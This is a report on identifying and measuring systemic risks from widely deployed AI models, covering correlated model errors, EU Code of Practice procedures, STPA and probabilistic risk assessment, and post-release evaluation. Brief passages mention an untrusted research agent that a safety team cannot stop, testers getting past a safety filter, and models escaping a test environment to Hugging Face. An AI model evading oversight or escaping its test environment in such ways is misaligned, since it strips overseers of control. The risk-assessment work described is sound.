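Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors. So did accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues cite separate work by Goel and colleagues that found the same tendency. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none. Neither company had announced any connection between the models.

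Similarity between models also weakens automated checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it gave the same ones.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are therefore not values of r, which measures how strongly models tend to be wrong at the same time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with unrelated errors would agree more often than random guessing predicts. The newest models in the hiring part of the study date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

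*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader objection, that any measure of excess agreement depends on how independence is defined and which models and questions are included. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each gets 55% wrong. Two models with nothing else in common will both be wrong on about 15% of all questions, compared with 9% if difficulty didn't vary. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.3 without any shared training or design. The reason fifty agents misread a notice makes no difference to a patient, but it does affect the remedy. If the notice is confusing, rewriting it would help where buying a different model would not.

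Models may also keep acting alike when they would do better by differing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded different ones, while human players learned to differ. The paper's own simulated freight market gave a more hopeful result, in that the agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules, since prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the agents did.

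### Who gets shut out

Hedden and Raghavan recount a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which one firm after another rejected a job applicant, Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. A widely used model doesn't have to be advanced to cause this kind of harm.

In a simulation with real résumés, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When twenty firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got none. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Variety among models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but far more applicants were still excluded than would be expected by chance. Some of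 them may have been unsuitable for the job.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews matter less than jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people stay jobless however many algorithms the firms use. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring itself, they found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better if firms shared one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. With a shared model, sending thirty applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times when firms ranked at random. People with time to apply everywhere therefore had less of an advantage. But firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

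The reply is weaker where the number of successful applicants isn't fixed. If every bank lends to anyone above a certain score, a shared error can leave a creditworthy borrower unable to get a loan from any of them, and the loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else instead.

### The case for sharing a model

The best argument for a shared model is that it may be more reliable. Suppose fifty hospitals can choose between separate models that each fail independently in 1% of weeks and one shared model that fails in 0.5% of weeks, affecting all fifty at once. The shared model halves the average number of hospitals affected each week, from 0.5 to 0.25. If each hospital's failure harms only its own patients, and the harm doesn't grow when other hospitals fail too, the shared model is the better choice.

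The answer changes if hospitals can cover for one another when up to five fail at once. With separate models, failures would exceed that limit less than once in a thousand years, while with the shared model they would exceed it about once every four years. Findings by Kim and colleagues suggest that real models are unlikely to be fully independent, so the first figure is too optimistic. Still, the choice between separate and shared models depends mainly on whether fifty failures at once do much more harm than fifty spread over several years.

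A shared model also lets people find and repair faults in one place. If one hospital discovers that the model confuses vials with boxes, the developer can correct it for all fifty. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination, which may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm determines the outcome. They add that human judgements aren't independent either, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. But a faulty repair also reaches everyone at once, and OpenAI's outages began with this kind of central change.

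Combining several algorithms into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores, could keep both advantages. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble made the best selections, separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm was worse by a larger margin. They doubt that an ensemble is always practical, because someone has to collect the data and build every component. An ensemble that runs in one data centre would also stop working if that data centre failed.

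They find another objection more compelling, that a shared system may stop trying new things. In their simulation, people choose one after another between two options, each picking whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, early bad luck can make them all abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with separate records were more likely, between them, to identify the better option. Similarly, if a new medicine supplier delivered its first two orders late, fifty agents with a common record might all drop it. With separate purchasing departments, those that had never had a late delivery would keep ordering and find out whether the supplier was reliable.

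## Methods for identifying systemic risks before release

A model that passes its own tests can still cause ordering spirals, shared outages and identical mistakes, so developers have to look beyond those tests to find these problems before release. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this search but largely leaves the choice of technique to the developer. Engineers designed most of the available techniques for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they are harder to apply to frontier AI.

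### The procedure in the Code of Practice

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a provider starts by listing the potentially systemic risks its model could create, based on the five types of harm in Appendix 1. It must consider incidents and near misses, evidence from models already in use, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For a model that fifty hospitals will use to order medicine, the list might include shortages, leaks of patient data and a loss of purchasing skill among hospital staff.

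The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A shortage could develop quickly and affect many hospitals. Its sources include the agents' access to an ordering tool and their reactions to one another. The four mandatory risks, which include loss of control, go on the final list whatever this analysis shows.

For every risk on the final list, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios describing how the harm could occur. The measure is one sentence long, and the provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. "Medicine shortage" would be too vague to test. A useful scenario would specify that a false notice reaches all fifty agents, that their orders exceed the supply, and that a hospital with a more cautious agent receives half of what it needs.

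Because the provider selects the systemic risks before it writes the scenarios, it can miss risks that look systemic only after someone has worked out how they would spread. For example, one agent that orders 25 units instead of 20 seems harmless until someone considers how the effect could spread. The provider can avoid missing such risks by drafting rough scenarios before it selects, which the Code allows.

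Measure 3.1 covers information from outside the model's own tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys or community consultations about effects on people. According to the Code's recitals, providers should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. If only 15 of the hospitals used the ordering rule that causes the spiral, their orders would settle, and an assessor who ignored the growth in use would conclude that the system was stable.

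Under Measure 3.3, the provider then models each risk by working out the path from the model to the harm. The modelling must build on the scenarios and use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, but the measure does not specify any. Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a range of probabilities.

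Before release, the provider reports the results to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to explain in the report its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems. This may be the most useful requirement for interoperability risk. If a provider writes that it expects a person to approve every purchase, the AI Office can check whether this happens once hospitals start using the agents.

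### What the standard techniques take in and produce

The techniques in this table appear in the review by Ziosi and colleagues, who take most of them from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment.

| Technique | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | The intended process, plus guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" | Departures from the intended process, with causes and consequences |
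| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | A group discussion, with prompts such as "timing" and "amount" | Risks, their sources and possible controls |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of the system's parts | The ways each part can fail, with causes, effects and controls |
| Fishbone diagram | One harmful event | A branching diagram of its possible causes |
| Scenario analysis | Past trends, or an imagined but credible future | Accounts of what might happen and with what consequences |
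| Consultation | The experience of people whom the system affects | Uses and harms that the developer may not have considered |

In a HAZOP session on the hospital agent, the group would apply each guide word to each quantity in the process. "No" applied to the order means the ward receives nothing, and "more" means it receives too much. A SWIFT session is looser. Someone might ask, "What if the stock notice arrives a day late?", and the group would work out what the agent would do.

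FMEA examines individual parts more thoroughly but can miss problems in how they interact. The mix-up between vials and boxes, for example, might not appear on a list of failures, because neither program has failed. A HAZOP group could find it by asking how ten times too much medicine might arrive.

A fishbone diagram works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The group writes "ward without medicine for more than a day" at the head of the fish and draws the causes as bones, perhaps with separate bones for staff, software and suppliers. Scenario analysis usually works forwards. The scenarios in a British government exercise that Ziosi and colleagues cite range from gradual adoption of AI to global catastrophe. Such broad scenarios can help a government plan, but a developer can't use them to decide which connection to check.

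Consultation depends on inviting the right people. For self-driving cars, one standard lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. The equivalent list for the hospitals would include ward pharmacists, patients and the wholesaler's sales staff. Many frameworks recommend this kind of consultation, but Ziosi and colleagues find that systematic methods for it remain limited or underused.

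Developers can also start from a published list of AI risks, but such a list doesn't tell them which risks matter in a particular case. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that occasionally writes false summaries. The errors may hardly matter when it summarizes a film review read for pleasure, but they could matter a great deal when it summarizes a legal contract. They propose examining the model, its training data, the prompt, the use and the setting separately, and letting the use determine which risks deserve attention. Each group of specialists would assess the part it knows best, while that knowledge is still available.

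If a model and its use are assessed separately, a company that changes the use could keep the assessment of the model and redo only the rest. The weakness for frontier developers is that they need the customer, such as a bank or hospital, to supply much of the information about the use.

### Looking for unsafe actions where nothing has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it, and engineers have used it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. In STPA, a "controller" is anything that gives commands, including a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.

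The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a dangerous state in which, as *E-LENS* (2025) explains, no loss has occurred yet. A patient who goes untreated is a loss, and a ward with less than a day's supply of medicine is in a hazardous state.
2. They draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
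3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe if the controller didn't give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or continued it for too long.
4. They work out why a controller might do this. It may have a mistaken picture of the situation, receive no confirmation that a command worked, or face conflicting goals.

The causes then become safety requirements. This table applies the method to one command, the hospital agent's weekly order.

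| Order | Unsafe result | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The ward runs out | The agent reads "temporarily limited" as "discontinued" | Alert staff if no order has gone out by a set day |
| Given wrongly | The agent orders 20 boxes instead of 20 vials | The two systems use different units | State the unit in every order and reject orders above a cap |
| Given at the wrong time | The order arrives after the wholesaler has shared out the week's stock | Staff approve the order too late | Set an approval deadline before the wholesaler's |
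| Continued too long | The agent keeps placing enlarged orders after someone withdraws a false shortage report | Last week's deliveries still reflect other hospitals' inflated orders | Limit how many weeks an agent may exceed its normal order |

In three of the four rows, every program does what its makers intended. The table covers only one command, and a full analysis would also examine the purchasing manager's power to stop the agent, the wholesaler's power to ration stock and the developer's power to replace the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that harms from AI arise through interactions among technical components, people and institutions, so the diagram should include executives and regulators as well as software.

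When Mylius wrote *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), frontier developers' safety policies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way to find hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. He concentrated on one of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions back to their causes.

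Some causes were technical, such as a command that fails unnoticed because nothing checks the result. Others were organisational, as in one scenario where the safety team detects a problem but lacks the authority to stop the agent while managers want the research finished. An earlier safety argument for the same scenario did not make these causes explicit, although its writers intended only a sketch. Mylius did not compare STPA with another systematic method and accepts that one might have found the same causes. The study is therefore good evidence that STPA finds more than a quick sketch does, but not that it is the best method available.

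One objection to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is that it takes too much time. Mylius points to a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months on it part-time. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial examined the reliability of Google's own services, which its engineers could inspect, so analyzing a frontier model built into other companies' products may take longer.

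Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of an STPA analysis, since the method divides the work into small tasks that people can check. This could make a full analysis much cheaper. But if a developer used its own model to list that model's hazards, the list might have the same blind spots as the model.

### Tracing harm from a model through society

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Probabilistic risk assessment does both. It gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to calculate how likely a sequence of events is to damage a reactor's core.

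In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) redesigned the method for systems that have little history of failure and can affect all of society. They chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors begin with a catalogue of entries in ten groups. Seven groups describe the AI system, including its reasoning, autonomy, dangerous knowledge and affordances, and three cover harm to individuals, society and the natural world. For each entry, the assessors hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. For the hospital agent's access to tools, the highest level might be permission to order any quantity from any supplier.

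Methods for identifying systemic risks cover harm from competence as well as from mistakes. An agent might misread 20 as 200, but it might also secure medicine for its own hospital so effectively that other hospitals go short. A test of the agent's accuracy would not reveal the second danger.

The assessors then connect the system to the harm through a chain of causes. For the hospitals, it could run as follows:

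ordering tool → inflated order → wholesaler rations its stock → another hospital runs out → patients go untreated

Assessors build some causal chains forwards from a property of the system and others backwards from a harm. A harm that no forward chain reaches suggests they have missed something.

To trace how a harm grows or changes as it moves through society, Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 mechanisms. These include "accumulation", in which small harms add up, "correlation", in which many users' decisions go wrong together, and "entrainment", in which people come to depend on the system. In one example that combines several of these, a model makes slightly biased diagnoses, the errors add up over many patients, other healthcare providers adopt similar models, and medical practice adapts to rely on them. A single group of patients then receives worse care everywhere.

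This list is the part of the method most directly relevant to systemic impact. But it is optional, and the version Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard assessments leaves it out.

#### How the method obtains its numbers

Severity has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Parallel scales cover money, jobs and other kinds of damage. Wisakanto and colleagues calculated the thresholds by multiplying Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. They chose the starting point to give a practical range, so the levels are a convention rather than a finding about AI.

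Likelihood has nine levels, most of which cover a factor of ten, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". Assessors don't guess the likelihood of a whole scenario at once. They estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, then multiply the results. Suppose they judge that a false report has a 20% chance of starting an ordering spiral within a year. If it does, they see a 10% chance that a hospital that didn't inflate its orders runs out before anyone intervenes. If that happens, they see a 10% chance that at least one patient dies:

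0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Evidence for each step can come from tests, past events, simulations or expert judgement. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor could use that figure as partial evidence after considering how the test differed from real use. The assessor records the reasoning and assumptions next to the figure.

A grid then converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a 1 in 500 chance of one or more deaths is level 3. Team members make their estimates separately, discuss large differences and adopt the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. The final report card shows the highest level in each group.

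Using the highest level prevents a serious danger from being hidden by an average, but it also means that twenty moderate risks count no more than one moderate risk. A separate grid helps by counting the scenarios at each level. But systemic effects often consist of many small harms, so assessors should also describe the combined harm as a separate scenario.

### Which methods would find the ordering spiral

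Every agent in the spiral follows its instructions, so the spiral is a hard test for methods that look for faults. The verdicts here are based on how each method works, not on an experiment.

| Method | Would it find the spiral? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA on one agent | No | No part fails |
| Fishbone diagram | Partly | It can show inflated orders causing a shortage, but not the shortage causing larger orders in turn |
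| HAZOP or SWIFT | Only if someone asks about many hospitals at once | "More" applied to one agent suggests a single large order |
| Scenario analysis | Only if the writers already suspect it | It starts from what they can imagine |
| Consultation | Probably, if the wholesaler takes part | Sales staff may have seen customers inflate orders in earlier shortages |
| STPA | Yes, if the diagram includes the wholesaler and the other hospitals | It examines the information that each agent reacts to |
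| Probabilistic risk assessment | Probably, if the assessors use the list of mechanisms | "Correlation" prompts them to ask what happens when many agents act alike |

STPA has the best chance because its diagram shows both the commands an agent sends and the information it receives. Analysts would see that each agent relies on the share of its last order that arrived. They would then ask how that share could mislead the agent, and find that a low share may reflect other agents' large orders rather than a shortage of medicine. If they diagrammed only one hospital, though, they would leave out the other 49, and the share would seem to depend only on supply.

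None of these methods would by itself reveal the threshold of 40 hospitals, because finding it takes a calculation or a simulation. The wholesaler's sales staff could be the easiest source of the warning, but a developer can't invite them if it has never heard of the wholesaler.

### False completeness and guessed probabilities

Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that lists of risks may give a misleading sense of completeness without supporting data. The STPA table for the hospitals, for example, has no empty cells, but it omits the possibility that a manufacturer doubles production because it trusts the inflated orders.

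Mylius replies that coverage is even harder to check without a systematic method. That is true, but even with such a method, readers can check only which questions the analysts asked, not whether they were the right ones. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee safety or fully deal with dangers that nobody has imagined. They also warn that assessors may fixate on the examples in the catalogue and overlook more unusual risks.

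A more demanding check would be to give analysts the description of a system that later failed, without telling them what happened, and see whether they find the cause. The test environment from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face would be a good candidate. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using past events in a similar way to check probability estimates.

The objection to expert probabilities is stronger. Suppose the estimate for each step of the hospital scenario could be three times too high or three times too low:

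| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false report starts a spiral within a year | 6.7% | 20% | 60% |
| If so, a hospital runs out | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| If so, at least one patient dies | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| All three | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 19 |
| Risk level | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The highest result is 729 times the lowest, although each estimate differs from its middle value by at most a factor of three. Broad likelihood levels hide some of this uncertainty but don't remove it. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not reach the same result, and they rate their own method "low" for enforcing objectivity. They argue that a rough estimate with written reasons is still more useful than calling a risk "plausible".

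Their argument is convincing when a developer uses the numbers to compare remedies. If an alarm for pharmacists halved the chance that a hospital runs out, it would halve the total risk, whichever column is right. The argument is weaker when the developer compares the total with a fixed limit, because the choice of column could decide whether the model passes.

The tool also needs work. When Wisakanto and colleagues described it, it was an early spreadsheet going through its first user tests, and full case studies were still to come. Its fourth severity level for lost jobs starts at 12 million people out of work for a year, while the fifth, which should be worse, starts at 15,000. This is presumably a misprint, but an assessor who followed it would put a fairly small job loss in the second-worst category.

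### What these methods still handle badly

Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do. The frameworks cover affordances and the setting of use less systematically, which can obscure how a connection or permission changes the risk. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure to apply existing knowledge, so developers can correct it without waiting for new science.

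Established techniques are poorly suited to complex interactions because they don't capture feedback or unknown risks well. Fishbone diagrams, for example, are a poor fit for competitive pressure, in which each company's actions change what the others do.

Past incidents are of limited help in identifying events that have no precedent. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized cases rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Small ordering errors that pharmacists correct may never reach such a database, even if they are common.

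Assessors also have to record the controls that are already in place and how well they work. Many controls for frontier AI are new, and some have no sustained record in real use, whereas engineers in older industries can draw on years of experience with a valve or an alarm. For example, a hospital might list "staff approve unusually large orders" as a control without knowing how often staff reject an incorrect one.

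## Measuring effects in realistic settings and after release

Developers can measure some effects before release, such as how often hospital staff stop a wrong order. They mostly can't measure effects on institutions and markets until many people use the model, and by then it is hard to tell what the model caused.

### Three layers of evaluation

An evaluation can examine an AI system, the people who use it or the society around them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) calls these layers capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Its main example is false information. A capability test measures how often a system produces false information. A study of human interaction examines whether people believe it, which may depend on who they are and whether the application labels AI content. A study of systemic impact examines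 whether the public loses trust in shared sources of information, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers.

In the hospital example, a capability test would check whether the agent reads a stock notice correctly, and a study of human interaction would check whether pharmacists notice a wrong order. Neither would reveal the ordering spiral, because orders can grow without limit even when the agents and staff all do their jobs properly.

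Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most covered the capability layer, while few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Societies change for many reasons at once, and a model's direct effects may not be known until people use it. So before release, assessors may have to rely on forecasts or on experience with similar technologies.

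### What developers and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly).

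Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' reports scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team selected reports. It found outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was likely to cover bias in detail, but it included developers' reports even if they didn't mention bias. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the evaluation was sound.

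Reuel and colleagues left society-level effects such as inequality and concentration of power out of scope, so their figures don't measure coverage of the systemic layer. The figures show that developers report little even on topics they could study without knowing how customers use the model. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because developers used to report environmental costs fairly consistently, and that reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One company interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. There were only ten interviews, so this explanation is plausible rather than established.

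Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they need the developer's records to study its energy use or its customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. These include how much people use the model, which outside products contain it and which agent protocols it supports. Usage and impact after release were among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

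The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and a different set of companies may explain some of the drop, but Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. IBM scored 95, so extensive disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses. Both studies cover documents from 2025 and earlier, and newer system cards (the reports developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards) may be more informative.

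### Eight ways to measure an effect

No single method covers all three layers. The table applies the main ones to the hospitals.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test with the expected tools | Whether an agent orders correctly in a copy of a hospital's software | What happens in settings the developer doesn't know about |
| Simulation | Whether fifty agents could start an ordering spiral | How often real hospitals would have one |
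| Trial with people | Whether pharmacists notice wrong orders | Whether they still notice after a year of routine use |
| Staged release with a comparison group | Whether hospitals with the agent do better than those without it | What happens once every hospital has it |
| Usage data | What hospitals ask the agent to do | What happened to the patients |
| Survey | How far staff trust the agent | Whether their trust is justified |
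| Economic or health statistics | Whether shortages have become more common | Whether agents caused them |
| Incident reports | How a particular harm came about | How common such harms are |

#### Tests with the expected tools

Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires providers to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, for instance with equivalent tools and surrounding software. Samwald and colleagues tell providers to consider both the integrations they plan for the model and those already in use with similar models. If hospitals already order medicine through a rival's model, a provider needs to test for that use only if it knows about it and can't rule it out for its own model. The Code also expects providers to show that results hold outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real use.

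Realistic tests are still poor at finding rare failures. If 3,000 independent trial orders all go right, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed that often would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

But if all 3,000 trials use the same format of stock notice, they don't measure what happens when the wholesaler changes it. Testing ten formats may be more informative than running thousands of extra trials with one. Simulations of many agents can capture reactions that a test of one agent misses, although their results can vary widely between runs.

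#### Trials with people

A model that answers one question well may behave differently in a long conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that models with similar capability scores can affect people differently, and argues that tests of their impact need sustained interactions with different kinds of users. A controlled trial can provide these interactions. For example, researchers could give some pharmacists an agent that occasionally orders too much, and compare how many of its errors they catch in the first and tenth weeks.

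The strongest design assigns people at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before the trial begins. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, which gave a random subset of their developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The size of an effect can therefore remain quite uncertain even in a randomised trial with thousands of people. These trials also tested an older kind of tool.

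Results also depend on who takes part and what they work on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks. But in a field study, AI made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower.

#### Staged release

A developer can release a model to some customers first and compare them with customers who are still waiting. This tests the model in real use while limiting the damage if something goes wrong. The comparison is misleading, though, if the early users affect those who are waiting.

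Suppose 30 of the fifty hospitals get ordering agents during a false shortage report and the other 20 keep ordering by hand. Before the release, every hospital received 20 units a week. Afterwards, the 30 hospitals with agents receive 25 each, and the others receive 12.5. A standard comparison subtracts the change in the waiting group from the change in the first group:

(25 − 20) − (12.5 − 20) = 12.5

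The agents only move medicine from one group of hospitals to the other, but in the trial they appear to bring each hospital an extra 12.5 units a week. Once all fifty hospitals have agents, each is back to 20 units and orders start to escalate. The trial results would therefore have supported the release that caused the problem.

A better design would release the agents to every hospital served by one wholesaler and compare those hospitals with ones served by another, so that the two groups would not compete for the same stock. But the developer would need many wholesalers for a reliable result, and if the model is used nationwide, there may be no separate markets left to compare.

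#### Usage data, surveys and statistics

Developers can study usage without staff reading private conversations, for instance by having software sort requests into categories and report only the totals. If the hospitals' requests pass through the developer's servers, the totals could show that orders for one medicine are growing by a quarter each week across fifty accounts, but not that a ward ran out. The developer also doesn't see requests to a model that customers have downloaded and run themselves.

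Surveys can reach those customers and capture things that logs don't, such as whether staff feel able to overrule the agent. But people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. He et al. cite studies of early code-completion tools that found modest or no measurable effects, although programmers viewed the tools positively.

Economic and health statistics count outcomes regardless of their cause. They could show that medicine shortages had doubled across a country, including in hospitals that AI developers don't know about. But they couldn't separate the effect of AI ordering agents from that of a factory closure in the same year, and a shortage in fifty hospitals might barely change a national total.

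### Programming: more code, few extra releases

Programming is a good setting for testing whether effects at one level carry over to the next, because software records almost every step of the work. Two 2026 studies tracked programming work using different designs.

#### One company's attempt to double output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

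The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have attributed to AI a difference that existed before they adopted it. The estimates use data from 564 developers who were active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted the tools.

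The company came close to doubling its output in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. With strict controls for changes over time, the estimated effect reached about 1.5 times the earlier level, less than the near doubling in the company's own count. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not met the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

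The drawback appeared in code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence about flaws that take years to surface or about how well staff still understand their own software.

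He and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that using AI raised output, but they can't determine exactly how large the effect was because developers chose when and how much to use it. The company also placed no limits on AI spending and encouraged experiments, so the researchers suggest treating the result as an upper bound for the industry.

#### From code to software that people use

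In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on their AI use. According to Quartz (2026), they combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records. They used a matched event study, which pairs people who adopt a tool with similar people and compares how the two groups' work changes around the time of adoption.

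| Stage | Estimated increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The 180% increase is the cumulative effect of three generations of tools. Autocomplete alone raised coding activity by 40%, and adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%. The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan. IT Brew reports a similar pattern for agents that edit code alongside the developer, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

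They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and release it. Their estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at 0 neither can replace the other at all. A textbook production formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1 and, for simplicity, equally important:

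output = (½C^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but any similar model has such a ceiling until people find a way to speed up the human part.

The gap matters for estimates of harm as well as benefit. An assessor who expects the number of security flaws that reach the public to grow in proportion to the amount of code would estimate a 180% increase from AI. If flaws instead grew in proportion to releases, the increase would be 30%. Assessors could also underestimate harm if they relied on a measure of coding speed, which would have missed the extra load on reviewers that could eventually let more flaws through.

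### Why it is hard to trace an effect to one model

The programming studies had unusually good records, and they still show most of the difficulties that a frontier developer would face.

One difficulty is finding people whom AI has not affected. The 113 developers who never adopted AI worked for the same company as those who did. If they spent more time reviewing colleagues' AI-written code, they had less time to write their own, and comparing the two groups would exaggerate AI's benefit. The problem is worse for effects on society. For example, a student who never uses a chatbot still applies to universities that trust marks less because other students use chatbots.

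Some effects also take a long time to develop. The company took ten months to approach its target, even with a deadline and unlimited tools. A gradual loss of purchasing skill in hospitals might go unnoticed until the first long outage, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

People also use many models at once. Three notable models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, but the company's records didn't show which model a developer was using. They found no clearly larger gain for AI users after any of the three releases. So even a company that logs AI use every month may be unable to tell which model caused a change, yet under the EU AI Act each provider has to assess its own model. For many social effects, a provider can realistically estimate only the combined effect of similar models and its own share of their use. That share doesn't prove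 that its model caused the effect, but estimating it would prevent every provider from attributing the whole effect to others.

Finally, companies hold most of the data. He and colleagues needed a research agreement with an anonymous company. Firms that open their records may be more confident of a good result than those that refuse, so such studies together could give too favourable a picture even if each one is sound.

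### Monitoring and incident reports under the Code

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires "appropriate" monitoring after release. The provider must gather information on what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what its setting allows it to do and what effects it has. The Code lists eleven methods as examples, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups, support for outside research and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. The provider must take the list into account but doesn't have to use any particular method.

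If the provider sells its own product built on the model, it must monitor the model within that product. The Code has no equally specific duty for products that other companies build, such as the hospitals' ordering agents. This is a weakness because interoperability risk is greatest in those products, which the provider knows least about.

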